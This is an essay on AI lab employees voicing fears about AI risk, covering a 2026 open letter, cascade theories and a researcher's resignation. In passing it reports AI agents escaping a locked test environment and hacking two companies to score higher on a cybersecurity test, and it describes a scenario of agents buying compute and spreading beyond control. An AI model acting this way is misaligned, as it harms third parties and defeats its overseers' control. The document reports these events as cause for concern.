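Successful quiet influence is also hard to document. A researcher who talks an executive out of a dangerous plan can't easily publish the story without losing the executive's trust, whereas someone who fails and resigns is free to write about it. The record is therefore biased towards failures. Even so, an employee who keeps quiet to preserve her influence for a future crisis is relying on the kind of influence that has the least evidence behind it.

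### What insiders learn

An employee may also stay at a lab and keep quiet because of what she can learn there. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck and Anders (2026) tried to estimate the value of this information. Buck, a researcher at Redwood, compared a job at a frontier lab with a crystal ball that showed him everything he would otherwise learn in the coming months. He guessed that the job was about as useful for making AI go well as a crystal ball that saw 2.5 months ahead. The median answer from the lab employees he asked was similar, but he was not very sure of his estimate and wanted someone to do a proper survey.

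The advantage is small partly because labs now release most models soon after finishing them. It was sometimes larger in the past. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model secret for about ten months. Employees also learn mostly about their own company, and they don't learn everything about it. Buck guessed that being a technical employee closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive.

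He thought the most valuable inside information was about how labs train models to behave well, what goes wrong when they do, and how far particular people can be trusted under pressure. Some employees he knew had moderately changed their views on misalignment after seeing this information, while others said it had made little difference.

This weakens one reason for staying at a lab, but less than the 2.5-month figure suggests. Buck is unusually well connected, and much of what he knows comes from lab staff who tell him what their employers would approve of. If all the worried employees left, he would learn less. The estimate also covers only information, not the power to change what a company does.

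Buck and Anders expected the gap to narrow for a while and then perhaps widen sharply. If one lab pulls far ahead because its AI is speeding up its research, it will face less pressure to release its models and may keep the best ones for itself. A two-month gap would then cover far more progress than it does now, and the public might find out only after the lab had made irreversible decisions. An employee who expects this has a stronger reason to stay at the lab. But outsiders would also depend on her much more, so she would need to decide in advance what would make her speak out.

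## The Pacing the Frontier letter: what 1,300 employees would sign

Lab employees who won't speak out alone may still do so together. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 lab employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement of about 150 words on automated AI research. The text is mild, and some signatories said far more alarming things in their own words.

### What prompted the letter and who signed it

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* lists several unsettling disclosures the labs made that summer. In June, Anthropic revealed that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code, and called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. On 21 July, a week before the letter came out, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on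 a cybersecurity test.

The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow the whole field. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the labs want a neutral, government-backed arrangement that would hold every company to the same rules at the same time and verify that they were slowing down.

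Dario Amodei and four of his Anthropic co-founders signed the letter. So did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

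OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). But The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the rival labs' discourse "overwhelmingly filled with doom" on the day his chief scientist signed.

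Most of the signatures arrived early. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 on the first day. The total was 1,224 a day later, and Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* soon put it above 1,290. It had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

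On the first evening the researcher Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company had signed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduced his figures:

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Trask took employee counts from LinkedIn and counted signatures by searching the letter's web page for each company's name, which could count someone twice if they had also left a comment. akrolsmir's copy of the list from the same day has slightly fewer names for each company (533, 330 and 191), which barely changes the shares. The Google figure has a bigger problem, because Google employs far more than 10,219 people. That count must cover mainly DeepMind, but the signatories include people from other parts of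 Google, such as its cloud business, so DeepMind's own share is probably below 1.9%.

These percentages also cover all employees, including recruiters and account executives. Mowshowitz pointed out that a much larger share of the best-known researchers had signed. He also noticed that Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing.

### What the wording left out

The letter's most alarming passage warns of "a real risk" that AI will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories don't describe what might happen to people after that, estimate the danger, mention extinction or ask anyone to slow down yet.

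Signers could add a personal comment, and 70 of the first 1,134 did. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wanted a coordinated slowdown, described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want "an internationally coordinated slowdown, or an indefinite ban on AI development". Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, wrote that the industry is trying to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them, and called this "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do".

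In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Drake Thomas of Anthropic endorsed the letter as written but listed where he differed from its tone. He put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at about 40%. He saw another 30% chance of a future with some good things in it that fell radically short of what a wiser civilisation could have had. He warned that these numbers were very rough and changed from day to day. Someone who read only the letter would hardly guess that one of its signatories thought a good future was less likely than not.

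The letter was a case of partial reticence for Gao and Thomas, but it expressed roughly what some other signatories believed. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely ones, and Danny Sawyer of Google worried that a careless attempt at pacing could do more harm than good. All three still wanted the option to slow down. A joint statement can include only what its least worried signatory will accept, so the text doesn't show how worried the typical signatory is.

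The comments don't settle this either. None of the 70 contains the word "extinction", and only about half a dozen clearly refer to humanity's survival. Some people commenting under their own names may be holding back too, but most probably wanted to discuss other things, such as competition with China or the power of large companies.

The signatories disagree on what "pace" means. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, said that he and most of the signatories he knew meant a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". Carroll had mentioned an indefinite ban. If a government built the tools they both asked for, they might want it to use them in opposite ways.

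### Whether the softer wording was worth it

Mowshowitz would have gone further, but he thought the letter was about as candid as it could be without losing important signatories. He noted that the organisers asked for preparation rather than action, wrote "pace" instead of "pause" or "slowdown", and did not spell out the threat to human existence. People could therefore sign even if they doubted that it was time to slow down or had no settled view of the risk.

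Nate Soares, who had urged lab staff the year before to say plainly that stopping would be better, called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but said it was still "softpedaling". He went through it clause by clause:

- **A better future that is "not guaranteed".** Soares wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or one above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would start a statement by saying that the bridge could create better commutes.
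- **"Emerging risks".** He thought readers would take this to mean AI models that break out of tests and hack other companies, whereas signatories could privately mean machines that replace humanity.
- **"Security measures" and "oversight".** These sound like ordinary solutions to an ordinary problem. Soares thought human security measures would be useless against an AI that had really begun to improve itself.
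- **The option "to buy time".** He would have written that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". He thought the word "may" already protected signatories from committing themselves.

Mowshowitz strongly agreed with that last sentence and was sad that the opening one was not stronger. But he thought many fewer people would have signed if the letter had used the word "stop". He defended security and oversight as necessary, even if not sufficient. He fully conceded Soares's point about "emerging risks", writing that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and that this was the right choice.

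Ball's history offers some support for Mowshowitz. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that Ball pushed back on it because it lacked details on how a moratorium would work. Nine months later, he said he was proud to have signed the pacing letter because it would be negligent not to have a plan. Ball is only one person, but a useful example because he had previously worked on AI policy in the Trump White House.

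Nobody knows how many others would have refused a blunter text. The organisers could have found out by adding a second, stronger sentence for each signatory to accept or decline. The letter would have kept all its names, and readers would have learned how many of the 1,324 agreed with Soares.

Deliberate ambiguity is harder to defend than a modest request, because it may leave a legislator with a false belief that the signatories could have corrected. The sentence about losing control reduces this problem, because it shows that the danger goes beyond hacking. The personal comments also help if the legislator reads them.

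Some politicians did understand the letter as a grave warning. In August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their own scientists had called for "a pause button" to avoid catastrophe, and demanded that the companies pause at once. In September the legislators behind three state AI laws used the letter's vocabulary in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), in which they called coordinated initiatives to pace the frontier probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. These politicians were already among the most worried in the country, so their reactions are weak evidence of how a sceptic would read "emerging risks". An anonymous signatory from Anthropic wrote that many politicians still seemed to think AI's capabilities might be marketing, while people inside the companies were debating whether AI would advance itself beyond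 human control "in two years or four".

### Why people who agree may all stay silent

Before the letter, a frightened employee could not have known that a thousand others would sign the same warning. In *Now out of Never*, a 1991 article on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, the economist Timur Kuran explained how a whole society can underestimate opposition in this way. People hid their dislike of their governments, which made the governments look invincible and misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed. Once enough people lost their fear, open opposition could grow very quickly, and it surprised even those who took part.

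Kuran calls this preference falsification. Most quiet lab employees do something milder. They avoid the subject without praising what they dislike. But silence can have the same effect if colleagues take it for agreement.

In Kuran's theory, a person deciding whether to speak weighs two harms. *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania* describes the first as external, meaning what other people will do to her if she speaks, which shrinks as more people join in. The second is internal, the loss of autonomy and integrity she feels when she hides her view. She speaks once the external harm drops below the internal one. Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that everyone would rather express their preferences honestly than falsify them, although how much they mind falsifying them varies.

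In Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), a person's threshold is the number of others who must act before her own benefits from joining exceed her costs. Kuran's two costs are one way to explain that threshold. Granovetter's model also explains why Leahy and Gabe wanted people to speak together.

In a hypothetical example, ten researchers all want the labs to slow down. Each would lose 10 points by speaking out, minus one point for every colleague who has already spoken. By hiding her view, the first researcher would lose 10 points, the second 9, the third 8 and so on, down to 1 for the tenth. Each speaks as soon as she would lose at least as many points by hiding as by speaking. In a second version, the fourth researcher would lose 6 points by hiding instead of 7, and everything else stays the same.

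| Colleagues who have spoken | Cost of speaking | Highest cost of hiding among those still silent | The same, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

In the original group, the fourth researcher speaks after three others have. That lowers the penalty for speaking to 6, which is low enough for the fifth, and eventually all ten speak. After the change, the fourth researcher will speak only after four others have. Nobody else is willing to go fourth, so the cascade stops and seven people stay silent.

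All ten still want a slowdown, and the average burden of hiding that view has only fallen from 5.5 points to 5.4. An anonymous survey would show no difference in opinion between the two groups, but a journalist counting public statements would report a consensus in one and a small dissenting minority in the other.

An employer can restart the cascade without changing anyone's mind. Suppose the lab tells its staff that it doesn't object, and this lowers the risk of speaking by one point. The risk is then 6 after three people have spoken, so the fourth researcher joins them and eventually all ten speak. If the lab's approval removed the risk entirely, all ten would speak without waiting for each other. Softer wording could have the same effect by making the statement less risky to sign. The list would have ten names in every case, so a long list doesn't prove that the signatories were brave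 or that they gave each other courage.

### Earlier letters

Lab employees had signed public letters before, with very different amounts of support from their employers. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked the companies to stop using agreements that ban criticism about risk. Six of them stayed anonymous, as The Hill reported, and the only current employee to give his name was Neel Nanda. That September a larger group asked California's governor to sign SB 1047, the safety bill he then vetoed. The texts of the 2023 and 2025 statements appear in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*

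| Letter | Demand | Employers' position | Lab staff who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make preventing extinction from AI a global priority | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed | Probably dozens of current staff; no official count |
| Letter on SB 1047, September 2024 | Sign a bill requiring safety precautions for the most powerful models | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill; Anthropic gave it qualified support | More than 100, counting former staff |
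| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | No major lab endorsed it | No official count of current staff |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | 1,324 by 2 August |

The extinction statement contains the most frightening word but asks for almost nothing, while the pacing letter makes a more definite request in less frightening language. Only the superintelligence statement combines an alarming premise with a demand that would stop the labs from doing what they were founded to do, and no lab endorsed it.

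The raw totals exaggerate how much braver employees have become, because the labs have grown enormously. A reader of Mowshowitz's post recalled a fairer comparison, the November 2023 letter in which OpenAI's staff successfully pressed the board to bring back Sam Altman. That letter had nothing to do with safety policy, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed it within days, when their company and their shares were at stake. In July 2026, about 3% of OpenAI's employees signed a letter that the company supported. Evidently, many employees were not waiting for permission to express a hidden fear. They may have disagreed, not known about the letter, or not thought much about it.

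### Whether the letter broke a silence or employers removed the cost

There is good evidence that company approval mattered. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, so at least one company was involved before its employees' names appeared. Anthropic had called in June for a way to pause, so an engineer there who signed in July was agreeing with her chief executive and was unlikely to embarrass the company.

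Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, responded to the letter, "They could just stop." This is unfair to most of the signatories, who can't stop anything by themselves, but it has some force against the executives among them. The executives reply that a lab that stops alone will lose to the others, which is the reason the letter gives for wanting an international effort.

Employer approval can't fully explain who signed. Meta did not endorse the letter and its chief executive was publicly mocking talk of doom, yet 62 of its employees were on akrolsmir's list. Swante Scholz of Google said under his own name that he worried "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make a catastrophe more likely. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, but Anthropic employees were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI employees. Amodei's own signature may have helped, or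 Anthropic may attract more people who are worried. Many of the anonymous signatories worked at Anthropic, so their chief executive's signature did not make everyone there comfortable signing by name.

The timing of the signatures fits a public cascade poorly. About 86% of those collected by 2 August were there on the first day. If thousands of employees had been waiting to see who else would sign, the total should have risen sharply once they could read the names, but it grew by only 190 in five days. A cascade might have happened earlier, while the organisers were collecting signatures in private. The organisers could settle the question by publishing when each person signed, without names, and when each company told its staff that it approved.

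Some people had also changed their minds. Mo Bavarian, who has spent years making OpenAI's models more capable, wrote that summer that he used to think it was too early to work on alignment but now considered it the most critical problem. He did not hold that view in 2023, so he was not hiding it then. OpenAI had disclosed its agents' attack on other companies only a week before the letter came out, and Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta who signed, called the attack a clear warning sign.

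So signing the letter probably took less courage than the list of names suggests. The letter could still have had much of the effect of a cascade, because each signatory learned that the others were willing to sign and that they had seen her name too. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave this "common knowledge" as his reason for signing. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people in China, the United States and the labs could all see that the others wanted to slow down too. He went further than the letter, which shows only that its signatories want to be able to slow down. No Chinese company is among the employers with the most signatures, and the economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if the American labs paced themselves.

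The letter surprised even well-informed outsiders. When Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, published new estimates of how the next few years might go, he had become substantially more hopeful that people would choose wisely, and he said the letter was a large part of the reason. Kuran's theory predicts this kind of surprise when people learn how many others share a view, but a sudden change in company policy would also have surprised Kokotajlo.

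Signing a mild letter might also make an employee more or less likely to speak again. It could relieve enough of her discomfort about staying quiet that she feels she has done her part, or she could find that nothing bad happened to her and say more next time. Some signatories did say more within two months. In September, Amodei called outright for slower progress, and Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning and several colleagues agreed with him. But the signatories had learned a lot in between, including that OpenAI had trained models for months while those models could use a shared message board, so something other than the letter could have moved them.

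## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the colleagues who agreed with him

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. That evening, in seven posts on X, he raised extinction and the conduct of particular companies, neither of which the July letter had mentioned six weeks earlier. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he was leaving the industry.

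### What Coxon said and what he gave up

Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they did not trust any rival to be as responsible.

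Coxon also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He denied that this was a marketing stunt and said that, if anything, executives and senior researchers understate their fears in the press "to sound sensible". This account of their wish to avoid alarmism came from a colleague rather than from them, and he named no one, so readers at first had only his word for it.

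Coxon gave up equity in Anthropic to speak out. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reported that he left after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, and just before Anthropic's stock-market listing. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He kept his equity in OpenAI, so he could in theory still profit from hype about AI. But he had just called OpenAI reckless and suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable, and neither statement seems likely to raise the company's share price.

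Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He resigned because he expected that it would, believing that a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He thought colleagues were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this helped them justify pressing on.

A few days later he told the BBC that his former colleagues were frightened and that some were making private plans. According to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026), a few were thinking of buying rural property in case of unrest. If true, this is better evidence of sincere fear than anything they might tell a journalist, though it is second-hand.

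### The colleagues who stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X that Coxon was correct. His reply came about 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, based on the times encoded in X's post IDs. Hubinger estimated the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one.

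The 10% estimate attracted the most attention, though it was fairly ordinary for the field. Nolan pointed to a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's admission that his own employer had no plan was more unusual. Lab employees interviewed by Gladstone AI in 2023 and early 2024 would criticise their own lab's safeguards only anonymously.

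Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing advanced AI at Anthropic, posted a thread in a personal capacity. He wrote that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come within a few years, and that researchers had no reliable way to align AI, only methods that "nudge AIs towards better behavior". He thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

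These replies largely confirmed that Coxon had described his colleagues' beliefs fairly, at least for some senior people at Anthropic. They are much weaker evidence that the beliefs were right, because Hubinger's estimate is a personal judgement, and he, Marks and Benton had worked at the same company with the same evidence.

On 6 September, two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called "An Alien Mind". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports his belief that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". His colleague Dean Ball described in a personal essay how AI agents might earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control. He thought a "genuine loss of control event" was entirely possible if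 nobody acted. Ball also told Axios that OpenAI lacked a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents and should have one.

None of these people seems to have explained publicly why he had not spoken so plainly before. There are several possible reasons, and only some of them involve strategic reticence:

- Hubinger had discussed models capable of taking over the world on LessWrong in 2023. He may have been candid for years with an audience that most voters never see.
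- The evidence had changed. OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies in July, and AI was visibly speeding up its own development.
- The July letter had shown each worried employee that more than a thousand colleagues would at least sign something.
- Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing on 12 September, four days after Coxon's posts. Senior staff may have known that their chief executive was about to say something similar.

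The last two would mean they had held back earlier, out of strategy or fear. Coxon's explanation, that people wanted to sound sensible, could cover both.

### Whether speaking out cost them anything

Neel Nanda predicted in 2025 that a lab would probably not fire an employee for stating their beliefs, but that senior people might stop listening to safety researchers who seemed like troublemakers. Hubinger was not fired; The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* still described him as Anthropic's head of alignment science in late November. There is no public sign that Marks or Benton was fired or that senior people stopped listening to them.

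Anthropic's leaders did not publicly distance themselves from Coxon or the colleagues who agreed with him. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The day before, Hubinger had quoted Amodei's essay and written that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

This is the best evidence so far against the fear of punishment, but it comes from a case where punishment was unlikely. Hubinger runs a team, and his chief executive shared much of his worry. Anthropic was also about to list its shares, so disciplining a safety researcher for candour would have helped its critics. An employee at Meta, whose chief executive had mocked talk of doom in July, can't infer much from it. Sidelining is also hard to see from outside, since nobody announces that an executive has stopped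 asking for someone's advice.

The warnings had consequences for other people too. When Senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei in October about frightening the public, he cited both Coxon and a safety researcher who still worked at Anthropic. But the warnings did not spoil the share sale, and The New Voice of Ukraine called Anthropic's stock-market debut a record.

Once Coxon resigned, Anthropic could no longer discipline him. *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, argued that he could have done more good by raising his concerns internally, unless Anthropic was ignoring him completely. That would be a good argument about Hubinger, who has a team and a say in how Anthropic does its safety research, but it is weaker for Coxon, a researcher who was four months into a job outside safety and had little internal influence to lose.

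### How politicians answered

Seven months earlier, in February, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team, saying that the world was in peril, and an OpenAI researcher left over ethical concerns in the same week. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* said that the subject of these warnings "hardly registers in the White House and Congress".

By Lichtenberg's account, politicians responded within about 48 hours in September. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, though paddo pointed out that Sanders had been drafting it before Coxon posted anything.

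The prediction that politicians would dismiss a blunt insider as a crank was wrong, at least about legislators. The people who would have had to carry out a slowdown were less receptive. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on the day Coxon resigned, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI. He was probably not replying to Coxon, who did not post until that evening. President Trump later called appeals for a slowdown a "hoax" that would weaken the United States against China, according to The New Voice of Ukraine. The British government refused to back a ban on superintelligence. By early December Sanders's bill had not become law, and neither government had made the labs slow down.

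ControlAI's campaign in Britain had shown much the same division, with backbenchers willing to sign a statement and ministers unwilling to act on it. Employees now have good evidence that they will be heard if they speak plainly, but hardly any that being heard leads to policy.

Coxon partly agreed with Bessent. He told the BBC that a slowdown would work only if it included China, because otherwise the lead would pass to whoever kept going. Bessent took it as settled that China would refuse, whereas someone who agrees with Coxon would want the United States to ask.

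### Whether the labs slowed down

Both companies' models had broken out of test environments during the summer. In response, the companies had already paused some evaluations before Coxon spoke, while they added monitoring and safeguards, according to Huamani's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in mid-August OpenAI was also slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities.

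The delay was short. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and by then it had been training a significantly more powerful model for six days. Anthropic was heavily using an unreleased system, Model 2, internally, which it described as one of many exploratory versions it never meant to sell.

After Coxon's resignation, the companies talked much more about restraint. Amodei called for slower progress, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him, which The News International noted was unusual for rivals. But paddo compared Amodei's essay with Coxon's posts and found that they agreed only on the danger. In paddo's view, Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing, and his agreement changed nothing. Coxon had written that a fix "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

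That verdict was reasonable on 13 September but looks too harsh by the end of November. By then Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve its security and had paused the general release of new advanced models, which costs a company money. Still, both labs had slowed their releases more than their development. They kept training stronger systems, and Anthropic's published charts showed new internal models in September and November.

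Companies also lobby in places that get less public attention. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

OpenAI gave investors and its rivals far more to react to that autumn than any worried employee did. In the week of the warnings, it released Astra, said it had built an "automated research intern", and announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Coxon's posts contained no technical secret and no date more precise than the end of the decade. Investors were certainly keen on Anthropic at the time, but that is weak evidence that the warnings drew in more money and competitors, as those who fear feeding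 a race would predict.

### Why this warning travelled

Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but far fewer people noticed. The table also includes a post by the entrepreneur Matt Shumer, who compared AI's coming effect on jobs to the eve of the pandemic.

| Author | Date | Subject | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, leaving OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
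| Mrinank Sharma, leaving Anthropic | February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Matt Shumer | February 2026 | AI and jobs | 56 million in 36 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, leaving Anthropic | September 2026 | Extinction | 169 million by 13 September |

paddo thinks colleagues made the difference. Earlier resignations met with silence from inside the company, but this time people who still worked there agreed, and one of them gave a number. This is plausible, and Hubinger replied early enough to have helped. But the earlier silence was not complete. Altman publicly answered Leike in 2024 that he was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. And in the week Sharma left, the OpenAI employee Hieu Pham wrote under his own name that he finally felt "the existential threat that AI is posing", without setting off anything comparable.

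Others point to a more receptive audience. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compared earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which the Hugging Face attack and AI's mathematical breakthroughs had since dried out. Lichtenberg emphasised anger about data centres. Opposition to them became a majority view in February and March 2026, and by September 64% of Americans in one poll rejected building them rapidly. People who resent their electricity bills may be readier to believe the worst of AI companies, though that resentment alone does not persuade them that AI will kill them.

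This explanation doesn't fully account for Shumer's post, which reached 56 million views in the same week that Sharma's reached about one million. People were therefore already willing to read an alarming post about AI in February, at least if it was about their jobs.

The messages also differed more than the comparisons suggest. Leike criticised one company's priorities and joined Anthropic the same month, so a reader could conclude that OpenAI had a management problem. Sharma said he was leaving partly to write poetry. Coxon condemned both OpenAI and the lab with the best reputation for caution, and he said "kill us all". Nate Soares would expect the plainer warning to do better, but too much else had changed by September for this one case to show that he is right.

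Coxon also had help. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that focus on AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. This looks like an ordinary press embargo, which can give a story a fast start. But the singer Sheryl Crow also urged her followers to take the story seriously, which an embargo doesn't usually achieve.

### Why reach is no evidence of truth

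Timur Kuran, who explained how hidden opposition can suddenly surface, also described with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein how a belief can spread without much evidence. They called this an availability cascade. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall examples or mentions of it. The more people talk about a risk, the more likely it seems, so still more people talk about it. Some also go along because they would look foolish or callous if they expressed doubt.

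A simple model of a related process, the information cascade, shows how weak a crowd's agreement can be as evidence. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each person has a private hint that is right 60% of the time. People announce their views one after another, and each takes account of earlier announcements but trusts her own hint if the evidence is otherwise balanced.

If the first two people both say they believe the claim, the third should believe it too, even if her own hint points the other way, because two hints outweigh one. The same is true of everyone after her, so from the third person on, the announcements reveal nothing about people's own hints. Someone who sees a thousand believers has therefore learned from only two hints, which raise the probability of the claim from 50% to about 69%.

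The claim may still be true, since cascades can spread true warnings as easily as false ones. But 169 million views don't make Coxon's warning more credible than Sharma's, as Lichtenberg also pointed out. Most of those viewers had no information of their own about the claim, and many may have disagreed with what they read.

Hubinger, Marks and Pachocki had worked with the models, and Pachocki had published before Coxon did, so he can't have been copying him. Their agreement should therefore count for more than that of a million strangers, but for less than that of three people who had studied the question independently.

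The two kinds of cascade may have happened in different places. Inside the labs, a few people apparently revealed fears they already had, which is why Zvi Mowshowitz called what happened there a preference cascade. Among the public, many people probably became afraid because so many others were talking about the danger. If so, employees who think the danger is tiny, as one at OpenAI said it was in 2025, may now also feel pressure to keep quiet around colleagues.

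### The sceptics and the missing remedy

Some critics doubted that Coxon knew enough. In a reply quoted in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer expressed surprise that he could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Coxon said it was four months, and he had spent most of his three years at OpenAI. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, compared asking him about extinction to asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. The comparison has some merit, since training a model does not make anyone an expert on what it might do to civilisation, but Hubinger's job is much closer to that question.

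Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, disputed the story that Coxon was a programmer who became frightened by his own work. Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, argued that Coxon had believed in AI doom before he joined either lab, and that an organised network had helped him choose when to speak. If Goertzel is right, Coxon's warning is weaker evidence of what he saw inside the labs. Coxon would also be a clear example of strategic reticence, since he would have worked at the labs for three years without publicly saying what he thought, then spoken when he expected it to do the most good. Goertzel's argument does not affect what Coxon's colleagues said about their own beliefs.

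Others thought the warning too vague to assess. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, noted that the companies were about to sell shares, and set out a standard formula in which risk is hazard times exposure times vulnerability. The exposure here is everyone alive and everyone who might live later. But "AI" is a poor description of a hazard, and Benthall asked what outcome could be as bad as extinction. The usual answer is permanent loss of human control, but Marks did not say so. Coxon was slightly more specific, describing systems that could "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources", but he did not explain how such systems would end up killing everyone.

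Critics most often complained that Coxon frightened people without telling them what to do. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) wrote that Coxon named no project to shut down, leader to remove or law to pass, and shared no emails or screenshots. The journalist Taylor Lorenz called this "vagueposting" and expected it to lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not really a whistleblower, since he had revealed no private information about either company.

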